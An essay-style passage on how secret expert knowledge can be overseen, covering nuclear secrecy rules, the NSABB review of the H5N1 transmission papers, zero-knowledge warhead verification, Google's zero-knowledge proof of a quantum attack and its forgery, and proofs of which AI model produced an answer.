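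An expiry date achieves little if the people who want secrecy can extend it whenever they like. Suppose secrets lapse after three years, as the House bill before the 1954 Act proposed, but officials renew nine out of ten each time. The average secret would then last ten terms, or 30 years. If officials renewed only half, it would last six years.

The automatic 25-year release of ordinary secrets does not apply to Restricted Data because it comes from a presidential order, which cannot override the Atomic Energy Act. The Act requires officials to make a finding before each release, so information cannot be released just because a date has passed. Congress would have to amend the Act before nuclear secrets could expire, and it might reasonably exempt weapon designs from expiry.

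Congress once tied the release of nuclear secrets to an event instead of a date. In 1992 it let the president publish Restricted Data about the nuclear stockpile if the United States and the former Soviet states in the Commonwealth of Independent States agreed to release such data reciprocally. It repealed the clause two years later. This kind of condition suits secrets whose danger depends on what a rival does, but it lets the rival prolong the secrecy by refusing to agree.

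### A smaller core of secrets

The Defense Science Board and Moynihan's commission both wanted the government to keep fewer secrets and guard them better. The Atomic Energy Commission took a step in this direction in 1948. According to Quist, it listed fields of research unlikely to produce secrets, and let the directors of its contractors' laboratories publish reports in those fields without first sending them to its declassification office.

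Opening a whole field helps outsiders more than releasing single documents, because anyone can again study the field, criticise the work and train for a job in it. Nothing changes within the core that stays secret, and the people who know that core decide where its boundary lies.

Four senior scientists who reviewed atomic documents for the army in 1946 wrote that "the facts of nature cannot long be kept as classified information", and that trying to do so for even a year or two was bad for the country. Their prediction has held up better for physics than for weapon engineering, which depends on test data as well as on facts that anyone can rediscover.

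### Outside review and the bird flu papers

A review body can judge secret work on the public's behalf if its members see the secrets but do not run the programme. The army's reviewers in 1946 did not meet the second condition, because they were scientists from the bomb project who ruled on documents in their own specialities. The head of the organisation that had produced a document also had to approve its release. Documents could be withheld because publication might weaken the government's patent claims, which had nothing to do with the hazard. Even so, the reviewers wanted more openness than the army did.

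The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee that advises the US government on dangerous biological research, was more independent. In autumn 2011 it reviewed two unpublished papers on whether H5N1 bird flu could gain the ability to spread through the air between mammals. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands had sent one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin the other to *Nature*.

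NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains why the board found the decision hard. The papers showed that H5N1 could cause a pandemic, which scientists had not known, but the details might help someone make a dangerous virus. In December 2011 the board advised the authors to publish their conclusions without the details others would need to repeat the work. *The NSABB Recommendations* (2012) records that the government endorsed this advice and passed it to the authors and journals.

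At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, the authors clarified their results and presented unpublished data. The organization then advised publishing both papers in full, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. Fouchier and Kawaoka revised their papers, and the board met again behind closed doors on 29 and 30 March. Its members questioned the authors, considered new unpublished data about the virus in the wild, and received a classified security briefing.

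The board then reversed its advice. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

The majority thought neither revised paper would enable anyone to do harm in the near term. They expected the results to help health officials watch for dangerous strains and plan vaccine stocks. They also feared that other countries would share less information about flu if the United States seemed to be withholding useful results.

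The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper could help someone do harm immediately. They doubted that health officials would benefit soon, because existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible strain before it spread. The virus might also evolve differently in nature, so the laboratory results could distract officials from more important changes.

The board could only advise. NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities* shows that the health secretary accepted the board's recommendations on 20 April. The journals published the papers in May and June.

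Outsiders learned more from this review than *The Progressive*'s editors learned from Judge Warren's secret appendix. They could read the vote and both sides' reasons, but they could not check why the board had changed its mind. *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, from the University of Minnesota's CIDRAP news service, noted that the board's announcement cited new evidence without elaborating on it. The later report gave more detail, but the briefing and some of the data stayed closed. The papers, the evidence and the international pressure had all changed since December, and a reader could not tell which change had most influenced the board.

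The voting rule mattered as well. If the board had needed unanimity, six people could have blocked Fouchier's paper.

The board's original advice also had a practical flaw. Some flu researchers and health officials needed the missing details, but the government had no system for sending those details only to them. Both the majority and the dissenters urged the government to build one. The board added that reviewers should identify dangerous research early, before the researchers finish a paper. By the time the board saw these two papers, it was too late to ask whether the experiments were worth doing.

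### Critics with access and a right to publish

A review body usually reports once, on a question someone else chose. An agency could also give individual critics access to its secrets and a contractual right to publish their conclusions. The agency could remove specific secrets from a critic's report but not change her verdict, and an outside arbiter would settle disputes by a deadline. METR had no such right when it tested GPT-5, because OpenAI's staff had to approve its report. The six dissenters on the biosecurity board came closer, since they were entitled to hear the classified briefing and the board printed their objections beside the majority's reasons.

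Giving critics access to a secret restores their ability to judge it, and public criticism may also force a correction. The usual objection is that every added reader might leak the secret. This matters less when many people already know it. Suppose 5,000 people know the secret, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leaking it in a given year. The yearly chance of a leak is then about 4.9%, and adding ten critics would raise it by about 0.01 percentage points. If only five people know the secret, adding ten critics would triple the risk. The objection is therefore strongest for the small, closely held core of secrets that reformers want the government to guard most strictly.

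In 1989 the Soviet Union invited independent American scientists to measure the radiation from one of its nuclear weapons, in what became known as the Black Sea Experiment. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) judges that the publications from this single visit probably still provide the most precise public knowledge of how a real weapon is built. Another government might see that as a reason to refuse a similar visit.

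Critics with access may also come to think like insiders. The agency decides whom to clear, and critics who want to keep their access have reason to stay on good terms with its staff. Ray Kidder and Hugh DeWitt publicly opposed their own laboratory's position, so access does not always have this effect, but nobody can count the critics who softened their views or never received a clearance. Fixed terms would help, as would letting an outside body choose the critics. JASON chooses its own members, though it lost a sponsor over this independence.

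### Successors from outside

A government that wants to be able to replace its experts can pay a separate institution to train others. Livermore gives the United States a second group of weapon designers, but they work for the same department as those at Los Alamos. Independent replacements were easier to find in cryptography because universities trained people with no tie to the NSA.

Weapon designers, unlike cryptographers, have to learn secrets, and each one trained outside the laboratories would be another person able to help a foreign programme. It is safer to train outsiders in a related subject that they can practise openly, such as checking warheads for arms control. University physicists have worked on this for years with ordinary metal and uranium plates, and people with those skills could staff an inspection agency even though they could not design a bomb.

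### Confirming a warhead without seeing its design

Under past treaties, Washington and Moscow mostly counted missiles and bombers. A treaty to dismantle warheads would require inspectors to confirm that an object in a container is a real warhead, but a detailed measurement would reveal its design. One answer is an "information barrier", a machine that measures the warhead and shows the inspector only a green or red light. The inspector has to trust that the owner has not rigged the machine, and the owner has to trust that it does not store the data.

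In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) proposed a measurement that never records the secret. They borrowed the idea from cryptography. The ordinary way to prove that 91 is not prime is to show that it equals 7 × 13, which reveals the factors. A zero-knowledge proof would convince a listener that 91 is not prime without revealing anything about them.

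*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012) illustrates a zero-knowledge proof with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they hold equal numbers of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same large random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that each pair matches. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the totals. If the totals match, the bags held equal numbers, but Bob cannot work out how many marbles came from either bag. If Alice had rigged one pair, there would be only a 1 in 10 chance that Bob left it for last.

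When the method is used on warheads, neutrons replace the marbles. The warhead's owner, called the host, shines neutrons through the object onto a bank of detectors, and denser parts let fewer through. Beforehand, the host secretly loads each detector with the number of counts that a genuine warhead would remove from an agreed total, which is 1,000 in this invented example.

| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
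|---|---|---|---|
| Secret preload | 700 | 450 | 200 |
| Counts through a genuine warhead | 300 | 550 | 800 |
| Total the inspector sees | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Counts through a dummy | 300 | 700 | 800 |
| Total the inspector sees | 1,000 | 1,150 | 1,000 |

A genuine warhead gives the same total everywhere, as if nothing were in front of the detectors. Real counts vary at random by about 32, the square root of 1,000. The dummy's excess of 150 is nearly five times that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

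The random variation must not reveal anything either. The host creates the preload by exposing the detectors to neutrons, so the preload varies at random in the same way as the measurement. The variation in the total then depends only on the agreed 1,000, not on how much of it comes from the preload and how much from the warhead. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) points out that the inspector could have generated such numbers herself, so she learns only that the objects match. A host who presents a dummy loses this protection, because the mismatched counts can reveal something about the design.

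A dishonest host could instead prepare a second set of detectors to suit the dummy. To prevent this, the inspector randomly assigns one set to the dummy and the other to a reference warhead that both sides accept as real. With one dummy and one reference, the host has a 50% chance of escaping detection in one round, but only a 1 in 32 chance over five rounds. With nine dummies and one reference, the host escapes detection if the reference gets the set prepared for it (a 10% chance) or if the test misses the mismatch. If the test misses one mismatch in ten, the host's total chance of escaping detection is 10% + 90% × 10%, or 19% per round.

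The test shows only that an object matches the reference, so the reference has to be a genuine warhead. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* describes one plan, in which inspectors arrive unannounced at a missile base and take a weapon at random to use as the reference. A country is unlikely to keep dummies on missiles it relies on to deter an attack.

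### Experiments since 2014

Philippe and colleagues first tested the method on patterns of aluminium and steel cubes hidden under a metal hood. The matching pattern gave flat counts. They tried four altered patterns and easily detected three. The fourth had one aluminium cube in place of a steel one. Its result would occur by chance about once in 77 tests, so they suggested a stricter standard or repeated tests.

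Experiments with metal cubes do not show whether a test can detect a dummy made from the wrong isotope, a form of the same element with a different weight. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues used a related technique to tell highly enriched uranium plates from depleted ones (*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, 2026). A uranium foil of undisclosed thickness masked the plates' properties. The inspector's equipment had no computer chips, because nobody can reliably check millions of microscopic parts for tampering. It had about 500 ordinary components, large enough to X-ray or take apart, and only 15 of them carried the sensitive signal.

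Kowitt and colleagues had no procedure for checking the detector, the cables or the neutron source, and someone could still tamper with a component during manufacture or shipping. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) likewise describes checking the inspection equipment as an open problem. None of these experiments used a real warhead, and since New START expired, the United States and Russia have had no treaty that would call for inspecting one.

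### Proving a finding while withholding it

An AI laboratory that finds something dangerous could, in principle, use a zero-knowledge proof to convince outsiders that the finding is real without publishing the method. Google did this in March 2026 for a finding by its quantum computing group. Babbush and Neven reported that a future quantum computer could break the codes protecting most cryptocurrencies with about a twentieth of the hardware previously estimated. They wanted to prompt owners to switch codes early without giving attackers a guide. They also argued that unsupported claims could themselves damage confidence in a currency.

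Google published a program that tests a secret design on 9,024 random cases and counts the resources the design needs. It also published a proof that the program had accepted Google's design. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the design.

Within three weeks, the security company Trail of Bits had fooled the program. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the company's researchers exploited software faults to produce a valid-looking proof of a better design, which could not have worked on a real quantum computer. Google fixed the faults, and its scientific claims stood. Such a proof can use sound mathematics and still fail because of faults in its program, so outsiders need to be able to inspect the program. Trail of Bits was able to, and it found the faults without learning what Google had kept secret.

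The secret lasted about two months. On 1 June the French researcher André Schrottenloher released *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026), which gave designs that needed similar resources to Google's. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) admits that he and his colleagues had half expected this. Gidney had found the original improvement, and they had already published the key technique in a paper four months before the proof. He compares secrets to lies, because keeping one means keeping others. This also makes it hard to guard a small core of secrets, since the techniques inside the core are often useful outside it.

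Gidney now thinks Google should have published openly. Announcing that a secret solution exists attracts people to the problem and makes the solution easier to find. A violent adversary also learns whom to threaten. *NDAI Agreements* (2025), a paper on how inventors can sell secret ideas safely, makes the similar point that in commerce, proving a process can achieve something is already a valuable disclosure. By September, entrants in the open competition described in *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) had beaten both Google's designs and Schrottenloher's.

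Two months was little help to defenders, who need years to change their codes. A zero-knowledge proof would be more useful for a finding that few others could reproduce, the "Einstein case" that Shevlane and Dafoe describe.

No AI laboratory is known to have published such a proof for a finding it was withholding. The weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in December 2026 would be natural candidates. A company that could already break a code could prove it by decoding a message an outsider had encrypted. If the attack needs far more computing power than anyone has yet spent on it, as VandeHei's report implies, the companies would have to prove how much it needs, as Google did. Outsiders could then judge how urgently to change their codes.

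When a result is less dangerous than the tool that found it, a laboratory can also publish the result and withhold the tool. In July, Anthropic published two code-breaking results from Claude Mythos while keeping the model from the public (Green, 2026, *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*). One was an attack on a signature scheme called HAWK, and the other was an attack on a weakened version of a standard cipher. Cryptographers could check both in the usual way.

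### Proofs about models, and what they leave open

Zero-knowledge proofs could also help evaluators who suspect that a company has tested one model and sold another. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), by Anthropic and academic colleagues, presents FlashProve, a system for proving which model produced an answer. The provider publishes a kind of fingerprint of the model's weights, and each answer comes with a proof that reveals nothing else about those weights except that they produced the answer.

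*Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a user can check a proof of which model produced an answer in about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. Making the proof takes 70 to 95 times as much computing as producing the answer, so proving even one answer in a hundred would nearly double the computing a provider needs. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress". If proofs come to need less computing, a regulator could confirm that a company was running only approved models without holding their weights.

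Such a proof identifies a model but does not show that it is safe. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prove that a secret program meets a public specification. The prototype works on small examples with exact specifications, such as a rule that a program must always eventually respond. Nobody has an exact specification of good behavior for a general-purpose AI model.

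Proofs of this kind let outsiders judge individual claims again. They do not train people to succeed the experts who hold a secret, or show whether those experts make good decisions about it. The Trail of Bits researcher had studied Google's proof closely enough to forge one, but wrote that without seeing the secret design he could not say whether Google had been right to withhold it.
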